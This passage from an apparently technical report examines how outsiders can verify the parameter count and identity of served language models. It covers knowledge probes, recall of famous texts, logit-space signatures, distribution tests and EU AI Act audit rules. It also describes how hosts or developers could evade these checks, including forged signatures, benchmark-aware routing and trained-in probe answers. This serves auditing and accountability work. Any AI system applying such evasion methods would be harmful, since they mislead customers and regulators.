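The direct comparison can also be wrong. Across all pairs of dense models, about 91% of its results that one model was larger were correct. The bound uses the largest reference model that the target appears to be larger than, so one wrong result for a large reference model is enough to make the bound too high.

The largest reference models are a further weakness. Both are 405-billion-parameter versions of Hermes, which Nous Research made by further training a Llama model from Meta. Li's probes estimated their sizes at only 22 and 58 billion, so the further training seems to have made them much worse at answering factual questions. They remember famous texts better, since Nikolić's held-out estimates for both were above 200 billion. But if they have forgotten some of these texts, a smaller model could outperform them, and every bound of exactly 405 billion depends on a comparison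 with them.

Models with the same bound can differ in size. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters, which is the size of Cohere's Command A, one of the dense reference models. Nikolić takes the matching bounds as a sign that OpenAI has stopped enlarging its models. But MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound and a listed size of 1,000 billion parameters, so OpenAI's models could differ in size by a factor of nine.

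The table compares these bounds with estimates from the revised probes, all run without reasoning. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o come from applying the revised line to their scores.

| Model | Lower bound, famous texts (billions) | Estimate, knowledge probes (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 1,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 2,200 |
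| GPT-4o | 111 | 390 |

The estimates from the probes and from famous texts contradict each other only for Claude Sonnet 4. The upper end of its interval from the probes is about 160 billion parameters, well below the lower bound from famous texts. Its many refusals explain the difference better than its size does, because a model that refuses to name an obscure researcher may still complete a line of *Hamlet*. A tester who used only the probes could have wrongly concluded that a stated size of 400 billion parameters was exaggerated.

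### Why recall follows total parameters

A mixture-of-experts model uses different experts for different questions. A fact stored in one expert takes up no space in the others, and a long, varied list of questions will draw on most of the experts. Recall should therefore depend on the total parameter count.

Li's results agree. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. The estimate for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B was 356 billion parameters, which is close to its total of 397 billion and far from the 17 billion it uses per token. The gap between 67% and 41% somewhat exaggerates the advantage of total parameters. The critics of the first version noted that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers the share of variation explained (R²) even if the relationship is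 sound. The typical error in estimating a held-out model's size was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

Nikolić's bounds rest on the stronger assumption that a mixture of experts can't recall more than a dense model with the same total parameter count. In Li's data, mixtures of experts score two to four percentage points higher than dense models of the same total size, matching dense models 30% to 80% larger. Newer or better training data might explain the difference, since many of the largest open models are recent mixtures of experts. Halving the estimate allows for a difference of this size but not a much larger one.

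If a developer states both the total and active parameter counts, a tester can check the total against the model's recall and the active count against its time to first token.

### Training and tools that change recall

**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The small model can't store more than its weights allow, but most models probably don't use all their capacity for rare facts, so a good teacher could help a small model recall more of them than Li's line predicts for its size. Open models allow a partial test. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on outputs of its much larger R1, and Li's line gives an estimate of 119 billion for the result. The estimates for three other Llama models of the same size are 58, 113 and 116 billion, so distillation made little difference in this case. It might have a greater effect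 if the developer deliberately used the teacher to supply obscure facts.

**Choice of training data.** A model learns a fact by seeing it stated often enough. Li found that page views on English Wikipedia predicted fairly well which facts models would know, with a correlation of 0.77 on 78 questions. The three hardest tiers, which separate the largest models, cover a narrow range of subjects, with 259 of their 600 original questions about computer scientists. A model trained heavily on academic papers could therefore score above the line without its developer intending it.

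A developer who wanted to overstate a model's size could add such facts to its training data. At 2 bits per parameter, 100 million more founding years would take up only 450 million parameters, or 1.5% of a 30-billion-parameter model. Li has published the questions, so a developer could train the model on the exact answers. A tester would need new, private questions, which Li says the same procedure can generate in a few hours. Varying the subjects would also help.

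A developer can make a model look smaller by training it to refuse obscure questions or to forget famous books. Nikolić does not claim that the text method withstands this, and notes that a provider might remove literature for copyright reasons without intending to hide the model's size. Models trained mainly to write code may also have forgotten much of the literature.

**Search tools and reasoning.** A model that looks up answers can answer correctly regardless of its size. Li doubts that the tested models did so, because none answered more than about 28% of the tier 7 questions, many of which a search would have answered. Reasoning before answering has a smaller effect on average, raising scores by 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs. That is enough to increase a size estimate by 40%, but for DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning raised the estimate twelvefold. Nikolić tested only models whose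 reasoning could be switched off. A tester should keep the reasoning setting the same for the target and the reference models.

### Grok and GPT-4o

Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have about 3 trillion parameters. His figure is unverified, but it is one of the few stated sizes for a closed model. On the revised line, a model with 3 trillion parameters should score 0.795, give or take 0.08. Grok 3 scored 0.768 and Grok 4 scored 0.766, so both scores are consistent with his figure. The sizes estimated from those scores are 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4.

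Passing this test only weakly supports the claim. A typical model with 1 trillion parameters would score 0.719, which is just inside the range for a model with 3 trillion. A typical model with 300 billion parameters has an expected score of 0.636, low enough for the test to reject a claim of 3 trillion. Nikolić's lists include no Grok model, and even a successful comparison with the largest reference models would have shown only that Grok has more than 405 billion parameters.

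For GPT-4o there is no stated size to test, but there are estimates from different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Estimate (billions) | Range (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | 200 | 100 to 400 |
| Knowledge probes, first version | 720 | 240 to 2,160 |
| Knowledge probes, revised (Li) | 390 | 120 to 1,250 |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | 139, if dense | at least 111 |

A size of 200 billion is compatible with three of the four rows. It fits the results of the revised probes but would not have fit those of the first version, although GPT-4o did not change in between. Any size from about 120 to 400 billion fits the same three rows, so their agreement does little to narrow down the true size within that range. The rows are also less independent than they look, since the probes and the famous texts both measure memorisation and would both be wrong if OpenAI's training data were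 unusual.

The methods' estimates differ more for GPT-4o's size relative to GPT-4. Erdil estimated from speed and price that GPT-4o was about an eighth as large. On the revised probes, GPT-4 scored 0.686 and GPT-4o scored 0.654, which would make GPT-4o about 63% as large. If a developer had claimed that GPT-4o was half the size of GPT-4, the probes would have supported the claim and Erdil's estimate would have counted against it.

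## Checking that the served model is the declared model

A size estimate applies only to the model that answered the tester's queries. The provider can send a customer's queries to a different model under the same name, in which case the verified parameter count is of little use to the customer, who would see only ordinary replies.

A host that sells access to a known open model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, is also making a claim about the model's size. A tester can check that claim by finding out whether the host is running that model, without measuring its size. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a host might run instead: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. Quantised and fine-tuned copies usually have the declared number of parameters, so a served model can fail an identity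 test and still be the stated size.

### The linear signature

The d-dimensional space that contains a model's logit vectors differs even between models of the same width, because their output matrices differ. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues proposed using this space as a signature. Let the columns of a matrix L be d independent outputs of a candidate model, and let ℓ be an output of unknown origin. The test finds the combination of columns that comes closest to ℓ and measures the remaining distance, called the residual:

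r = min_x ‖Lx − ℓ‖

If the candidate produced ℓ, the residual is zero apart from rounding. In the earlier four-token example, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. That model could produce (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4) but not (0.6, 0.8, 1.5, 0.4), which has a residual of about 0.06.

Finlayson and colleagues took an output from the Pythia 70M checkpoint (a copy saved during training) at step 120,000 and compared it with outputs from other checkpoints and similar models. The residual was low only for the checkpoint that had produced the output, and was high even for the checkpoints saved just before and after it. The test requires neither the prompt nor the candidate's weights.

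When the weights are public, the tester can use the output matrix W in place of L, so a single output vector with slightly more than d logits is enough. For Llama 3 8B, an API that shows five log probabilities and lets the tester alter them with a bias would supply 4,300 logits in about 1,100 calls. Measuring an unknown width of that size would take 4.6 million calls.

A tester can also save a model's space and some of its outputs, and repeat the measurement later. Finlayson and colleagues suggest what each result would mean:

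| Logits for the same prompt | Space of outputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the output matrix alone |
| Different | Different in a few directions | A LoRA update |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to the existing weights. Finlayson and colleagues left open how to detect it efficiently. The last row must also cover replacing the model, which changes the space too.

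They describe the test as one-sided. Two models are very unlikely to share a space by chance, but a host can move its outputs out of the declared model's space with slight fine-tuning, so a mismatch is weak evidence about size. A match is stronger evidence unless the host has faked it, which is easy because anyone who has collected the space can shift another model's outputs into it.

### The ellipse signature

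Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use a second constraint that is much harder to copy. It comes from the normalisation step just before the output matrix, where RMSNorm gives every vector practically the same length. If x̂ is the normalised vector, rescaled to length 1, the logits are

z = W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β)

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The possible values of x̂ form a sphere. Multiplying by γ and W stretches and rotates the sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, and β moves its centre. A model's outputs therefore lie on a curved surface within the d-dimensional space.

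To test an output, the tester reverses these steps and checks the length of the result:

x̂ = (W⁺z − β) / γ  distance = | ‖x̂‖ − 1 |

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, recovers the final hidden state from the logits. With log probabilities, the tester first centres both the output and W. In the four-token example, suppose γ is 1 and β is 0 in every entry. The output (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4) gives x̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so it lies on the ellipse. The output (1, 1, 2, 1) gives x̂ = (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so it passes the linear test but fails this one by 0.41.

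Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They first shifted each model's outputs into the other models' spaces so that the linear signature could no longer distinguish them. In every case, the true source had the smallest distance by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from its own second-to-last checkpoint.

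One complete output vector is enough to check whether the served model is the declared one, but the API has to reveal log probabilities for at least d tokens. With fewer, an output from the declared model falls somewhere inside the ellipse's projection onto those tokens. An output outside the projection still rules the model out, but one inside it is only weak evidence for the model. A constant temperature interferes less with the check because it only rescales the ellipse.

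### What forging an ellipse would cost

The only known way to forge the signature without the weights is to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The ellipse has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, where d is the model's width, and each output supplies one equation for solving them. For a width of 4,096, a forger needs about 8.4 million outputs, compared with about 4,096 to copy the linear signature.

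Each output takes a number of queries proportional to d, and the prompts have to get longer as the forger runs out of short ones, so the cost grows roughly as d³ log d. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimate a cost of $1,056 for babbage-002 and about $151,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model as wide as Llama 3 70B and priced like GPT-4 Turbo, they estimate $16.5 million.

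The forger must then solve the equations, which takes time proportional to d⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a one-million-parameter model of width 64 and timed the fitting for widths up to 256 on 64 processors. Those times extrapolate to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though Finlayson and colleagues warn that such figures are only for intuition.

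A better algorithm could lower this practical barrier, so it is not a cryptographic guarantee. A forger could also avoid the calculation by saving genuine output vectors and arranging them so that their most likely tokens spell out a chosen text.

### The ranking signature

An API that hides all probabilities may still reveal the order in which the model ranks the tokens. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* calls an order feasible for an output matrix W if some hidden state h produces it. In the four-token example, a hidden state (a, b) gives logits a, b, a + b and 2a − b. If token 2 ranks above token 1, then b is greater than a, so 2a − b is less than a and token 4 must rank below token 1. The order 2, 4, 1, 3 is infeasible for this model because it places both token 2 and token 4 above token 1.

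In larger models, nearly all token orders are impossible. A matrix with V rows and d columns allows at most about V^(2d) of the V! conceivable orders. For Olmo 3, with 100,352 tokens and a width of 4,096, that is roughly 10^41,000 out of 10^458,000. To test an order, the tester uses linear programming to search for a hidden state that satisfies all the inequalities the order implies.

The signature is sensitive to very small changes in a model's weights. The researchers took 100 complete rankings from a late checkpoint of Pythia 70M, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.00013. None of the 100 rankings was feasible for the updated model. A complete ranking isn't always necessary. The 2,481 most likely tokens in one ranking from Olmo 3 were enough to rule out the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Each check at that scale took two to three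 minutes.

The paper proves that it is computationally hard to construct a matrix that makes a given set of rankings feasible. The proof starts with models of width 2, where turning the hidden state through half a circle makes neighbouring tokens swap places in the ranking, one pair at a time, until the order is reversed. Deciding whether an arbitrary list of such swaps can come from real points is already known to be complete for the class ∃ℝ, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. A fast way to forge rankings would therefore also solve the problems in ∃ℝ quickly.

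The results of a small experiment are consistent with the theorem. The researchers generated rankings from a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns and tried to fit a second matrix to them. Fitting more than 50 rankings generally failed. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but the fitted matrices could produce none of 2,000 new rankings from the original matrix.

The theorem covers only the worst case, and nobody knows how hard the problem is on average. It also covers only forging a whole matrix, so someone might still find a way to forge single rankings. In practice, the signature's sensitivity is a bigger problem for checking a size claim, because the signature changes completely if a host lowers the precision of the weights.

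Limited access is a further obstacle, because OpenAI's interface lists at most 20 tokens per position, too few to identify a model. If the service accepts a long enough list of banned tokens, a tester can reconstruct the tokens' order by probability by banning each top token in turn.

### The layers behind the signature

All three signatures depend only on the last steps of the computation. The output matrix of Llama 3 70B has 1.05 billion entries, so a match confirms about 1.5% of the model's parameters. A host could remove half the layers and keep the output matrix, and every output would still carry the right signatures.

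The protection against forgery also fails for open models, where a tester would most want it, because it relies on the final layer being secret and theirs is public. A dishonest host could run Llama 3 8B, find the normalised hidden state of the 70B model that best reproduces each output, and pass that state through the 70B model's output matrix. The result would satisfy all three signatures. With a closed model, the forger lacks the final layer, but so does the tester, unless the developer shares it with a trusted third party.

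A signature can therefore expose a careless substitution of an open model, but not a determined one. A stricter check compares the host's replies with those of a reference copy given the same prompts. To pass it on arbitrary prompts, the host needs something that behaves like the declared model throughout.

### Comparing samples of text

Testers compare the distributions of many replies because exact comparison of individual replies doesn't work, even when the service always picks the most likely token. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the replies never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Small numerical differences between chips and programs can change one token, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

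Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, draw samples from the API and from a reference copy, and ask whether both could come from one distribution. They measure the similarity k of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. They then compute a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average k within the reference sample) + (average k within the API sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

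Suppose two reference replies agree at 12 positions on average, two API replies at 15, and a mixed pair at 11. The statistic is 12 + 15 − 2 × 11 = 5. If both samples came from the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal, so the statistic would be close to zero. To judge whether 5 is large, the tester can pool the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the statistic is at least 5.

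Gao and colleagues simulated the test with 25 prompts, an average of 10 replies per prompt and up to 50 tokens per reply. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median detection rate (power) was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that few customers would care about.

The test detected replacement by a different model in every trial, except within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B in 75% of trials. So a switch between sizes in the same family, which matters most for a size claim, is harder to detect than a switch to another company's model. The value of the statistic also doesn't indicate a difference in size. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models and found that those from the same family produced more similar text than those of similar size.

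### What the tests found in commercial services

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models across 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular host) at nine companies. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the declared model and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. Each test cost less than $1.

Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At that false-alarm rate, 31 endpoints that all served the declared model would produce less than one failure on average. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

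A failure doesn't show that a host served a smaller model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were unusually repetitive, which different sampling settings could explain even if the model was unchanged.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to closed models. Because the weights are secret, it compares the outputs of these services with those of the developer's official API. One reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper warns that passing the test would not prove a reseller honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

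### Subtle and occasional substitution

Cai and colleagues had less success detecting 8-bit quantisation. With the same kind of prompts and the same reply length, the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models and was often close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. Gao and colleagues had reported good power against every distortion except 16-bit weights, so the test's performance seems to depend considerably on the model and the set-up.

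A host can also substitute another model for only some queries. When Cai and colleagues mixed 20% of replies from a quantised model with 80% from the original, the test did no better than chance. This is because the test statistic is a squared distance, which shrinks to q² of its full value when a share q of the replies comes from the substitute. It falls to 4% of its full value at 20% substitution and to 1% at 10%. Because the random variation in the statistic is inversely proportional to the number of samples, detecting 10% substitution takes about a hundred times as many samples as detecting full substitution.

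*API-TAIL* (2026) instead looks at unusual individual replies. Some of a substitute model's replies are atypical of the claimed model at any temperature. In 200 requests with 10% substitution, about 20 replies come from the substitute. These may be enough to detect the substitution even though they hardly affect the average. On 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The method detected 10% substitution with at least 69% power in 13 of 16 settings.

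Simply asking a model for its parameter count is nearly useless, since Cai and colleagues got reliable answers to technical questions of this kind less than 5% of the time. Benchmark scores would easily expose a switch from a 70-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, but they barely reveal quantisation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2%, its 8-bit copy 77.8% and Llama 3 8B 62.8%.

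As with width measurements, a host that recognises the test can evade it. Cai and colleagues point out that the host could answer known benchmark questions with the declared model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Using private prompts that resemble ordinary customers' queries makes evasion harder.

### Detecting silent updates

Comparing text is too expensive to repeat every hour for many models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt that consists of the single letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average ten replies from each period. With ā_i and b̄_i as the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n as the number of tokens observed, their statistic is

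S = (1/n) Σ_i | ā_i − b̄_i |

If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.52 and another's from −1.20 to −1.30, S is (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06. As before, randomly reshuffling the replies shows whether such a value could be due to chance. When a token is missing from a reply's list, the method assigns it the lowest log probability in that list.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. They scored each method by the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, where 0.5 means guessing. Log probability tracking scored 0.915 and model equality testing 0.670. Tracking reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while model equality testing was reliable only when half the weights were removed. LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method. At GPT-4.1's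 prices, hourly tracking costs $0.14 per endpoint per year, and model equality testing costs $146.

The researchers then followed 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. They found an average of 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Nobody outside the companies knows what changed. The method responds equally to a new model, a new system prompt, different software and different chips, and its designers did not try to separate these causes. Where an API returns enough logits, the linear signature could help distinguish a new model from new chips, because a new model would change the space of outputs, while new chips would leave it essentially unchanged.

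Tracking also requires the provider to return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### Sameness without size

Each of these comparisons needs a reference. For an open model, the reference is the published weights, and a match with them links the service to a known parameter count. For a closed model, an outsider has only the official API or earlier outputs as a reference. If a developer claims 400 billion parameters and this month's outputs match last month's, the model could have had 40 billion in both months.

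Tracking can, however, show how long a size measurement made in another way still applies. Regular readings of the log probabilities could have done this for the two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo whose widths OpenAI confirmed. After detecting a change, a tester would have to measure the width again, since it may be the same even if the log probabilities have changed a lot.

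## Size claims in disclosure rules and how outside tests could check them

Most developers of closed models don't publish a parameter count, so testers usually have no claim to check. European Union law now requires many of these developers to document the number, but very few people see it.

### What developers must write down in the EU

Article 53 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare one set of documents for regulators and another for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on those models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the first set. In the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, one item is "the architecture and number of parameters". The European Commission's *Annex 12* lists the same item for the second set. Neither annex specifies whether to count total or active parameters, or how precisely.

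The precision comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign to show how they comply. It includes a *Model Documentation Form*, on which the required detail depends on who receives it:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | Size band | Size band |
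| General description of the architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Key design specifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | No |
| Compute for a benchmark task | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | No |

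The form has eight size bands, with boundaries at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The recipients are downstream providers and regulators, not the public. Downstream providers should receive their information without having to ask, while regulators receive theirs only on request. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

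The Act does not require these documents for most models released under a free and open licence if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The duty to document size therefore falls mainly on developers of closed models.

The form has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office can calculate them from other entries. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. If a developer reports 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for generating 100,000 tokens, the model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ / (2 × 100,000) = 70 billion parameters per token. This ignores the operations used for attention, which are few if the texts are short. A developer who understated the active count would have to adjust the compute figures to match.

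Other disclosure schemes require less or are voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. It requires developers to publish details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its parameter count. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard first published in 2023 by researchers at Stanford and other universities, included model size and architecture among its 100 indicators, but a developer that withholds them only loses points.

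### How much a test can say about a size band

A size band is harder to refute than an exact figure because it is a looser claim. If a tester's estimate is accurate to within a factor of f, the tester can reject a declared band only when the whole range from the estimate divided by f to the estimate times f lies outside it. The table gives the estimates that would contradict each of the larger bands. A factor of 2 covered all the held-out dense models in Nikolić's tests of famous texts, and the factor for Li's revised knowledge probes is 3.2.

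| Declared band (billions) | Estimates that contradict it, f = 2 | Estimates that contradict it, f = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | below 2.5 or above 30 | below 1.6 or above 48 |
| 15 to 50 | below 7.5 or above 100 | below 4.7 or above 160 |
| 50 to 100 | below 25 or above 200 | below 16 or above 320 |
| 100 to 500 | below 50 or above 1,000 | below 31 or above 1,600 |
| 500 to 1,000 | below 250 or above 2,000 | below 156 or above 3,200 |
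| over 1,000 | below 500 | below 312 |

A developer who falsely declares the neighbouring band would usually go undetected. For example, a developer might place a model with 600 billion parameters in the band from 100 to 500 billion. If the knowledge probes' errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the estimate would exceed 1,600 billion only about 8% of the time. For a model with 3 trillion parameters placed in the same band, the estimate would exceed that level about 81% of the time, or less if the model often refuses to answer.

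Lower bounds from famous texts also do little to narrow down a model's size band. The bounds of 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 rule out the same bands, those below 100 billion. Ruling out the next band requires a lower bound above 500 billion. The largest dense reference model has 405 billion parameters, so such a bound could only come from extending the fitted curve beyond the models used to fit it.

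Timing is an even weaker check. Timing estimates that used a width estimated from log probabilities had an average error of about 65% in parameter count. An error of that size would put a 75-billion-parameter model at about 26 or 124 billion, both outside its true size band.

Near a band boundary, the counting convention can matter more than the measurement. Mixtral 8x7B belongs in the band from 15 to 50 billion parameters, but reading its name as 8 times 7 billion gives 56 billion, which falls in the next band up. Counting active instead of total parameters would move Qwen3-235B-A22B down two bands. Before penalising false declarations, a regulator would have to make sure that everyone uses the same counting convention.

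### A size claim near the compute threshold

The AI Act ties its strictest duties for model providers to training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk unless the provider successfully argues otherwise. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

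Parameter count matters because it helps determine the compute. In training, each token takes about two operations per active parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Four examples show how this works:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
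|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 32 billion, out of 1 trillion in total | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | No |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at 111 billion active parameters. A developer with a dense 120-billion-parameter model could appear to stay below it by declaring 70 billion. The true size is only 1.7 times the declared one, so no method with an error factor of two could detect the difference.

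A tester can check more when the developer declares an architecture. Llama 3 70B has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers. If the developer declared those dimensions but had widened the model to 120 billion parameters, its actual width would be about 10,700. A rank test with 9,000 prompts and 9,000 tokens would show no drop after the 8,192nd singular value, which would refute the declaration if the outputs were clean.

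The developer could instead have kept the width and built about 138 layers. The model would then pass the rank test, and only timing could reveal the extra depth. On long prompts, the delay before the first token should grow with prompt length about 1.7 times as fast as for an 80-layer model. Depth estimates from outside timing were off by about 50% on average even when the width was known, so they can't reliably detect a difference of this size. An auditor running the model and Llama 3 70B on the same chips would have a better chance of detecting it, because the speed of the chips would cancel out.

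In the third row, the developer correctly declares 70 billion parameters but reports 15 trillion training tokens when it used 24 trillion. The result is still wrong, and no size test can detect the error because none measures training data. The form also has an entry for training time in hardware days, which is more useful here. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the first row corresponds to about 184,000 H100-days and the second to about 316,000. Cloud invoices or electricity records could confirm or contradict such numbers.

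The fourth row describes a mixture-of-experts model that falls in the form's largest size band but well below the compute threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission also mentions capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and access to tools.

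### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for its documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. To check a size claim, it could request the width, depth, number of experts and active parameter count, which the form doesn't require separately. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for false answers.

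The European Commission's *Article 101* sets those fines at up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply when a provider intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient to assess compliance. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, regardless of those answers. Evidence from public outputs could help at this stage. If outside tests put a lower bound of 400 billion parameters on a model declared at 50 billion, the AI Office would have a concrete reason to call the documentation insufficient, though not proof of a violation.

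The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access the Commission can demand. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access can cover the model's weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and internal state during use, and can match everything the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also set minimum speed requirements and require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without a log, the provider would find it harder to recognise a width measurement and alter the model's replies.

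The first formal requests went out within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In Mondaq's account, one group concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq's article does not list parameter counts among the subjects of the requests.

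No public case appears to exist of a regulator checking a closed model's declared size from its outputs. OpenAI's confirmation of five measured widths in 2024 comes closest, but neither those measurements nor the gpt-3.5-turbo estimate by Finlayson and colleagues tested a figure that OpenAI had already stated. Musk did state a figure for Grok, but Li's probes support it only weakly.

### A possible audit

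The existing powers would allow an audit in which the developer commits to a figure before anyone tests it:

1. **Declaration.** The developer files the total and active parameter counts together with the width, depth, vocabulary size, head counts, feed-forward length, number of experts and form of the output layer. It also files a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The auditor checks that the parts add up to the declared total.
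2. **Access.** An independent auditor receives complete logits from a single copy of the model with fixed settings, under a duty of confidentiality.
3. **Test.** The auditor runs the rank test on the declared width, with a threshold fixed in advance from trials on open models of similar design. Timing on known chips tests the depth, and recall of obscure facts gives a rough check on the total.
4. **Link to the public service.** The auditor sends prompts through ordinary customer accounts and checks that the replies come from the model that passed.
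5. **Renewal.** The developer files a new declaration when it replaces the model, and the auditor repeats the tests.

Confidential access makes the rank test easy to run. For a declared width of 8,192, the auditor needs about 9,000 short prompts. With a vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, the complete logits fill 4.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A customer using the old logit-bias method, with five visible log probabilities per call, would need about 20 million calls to obtain just the 9,000 × 9,000 values the test requires. The auditor should insist on 32-bit logits because coarser rounding can hide the weakest dimensions.

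The Commission would choose the auditor from a list of experts or from its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. To judge the auditor's independence, it must consider shared ownership, shared staff, and contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could make suitable auditors scarce, since researchers with the right experience often work for a competitor, as some of those who measured OpenAI's models in 2024 did.

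The audit could take place outside the developer's own systems. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology publication Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models.

Before the auditor's findings could lead to a fine, the provider would have at least 21 days to respond to them, and outside experts of its choice could examine the file. The auditor would therefore need to show how often the test rejects true declarations. Published results for the rank test cover six open models, which is far too few to establish that rate.

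### Who could forge the link

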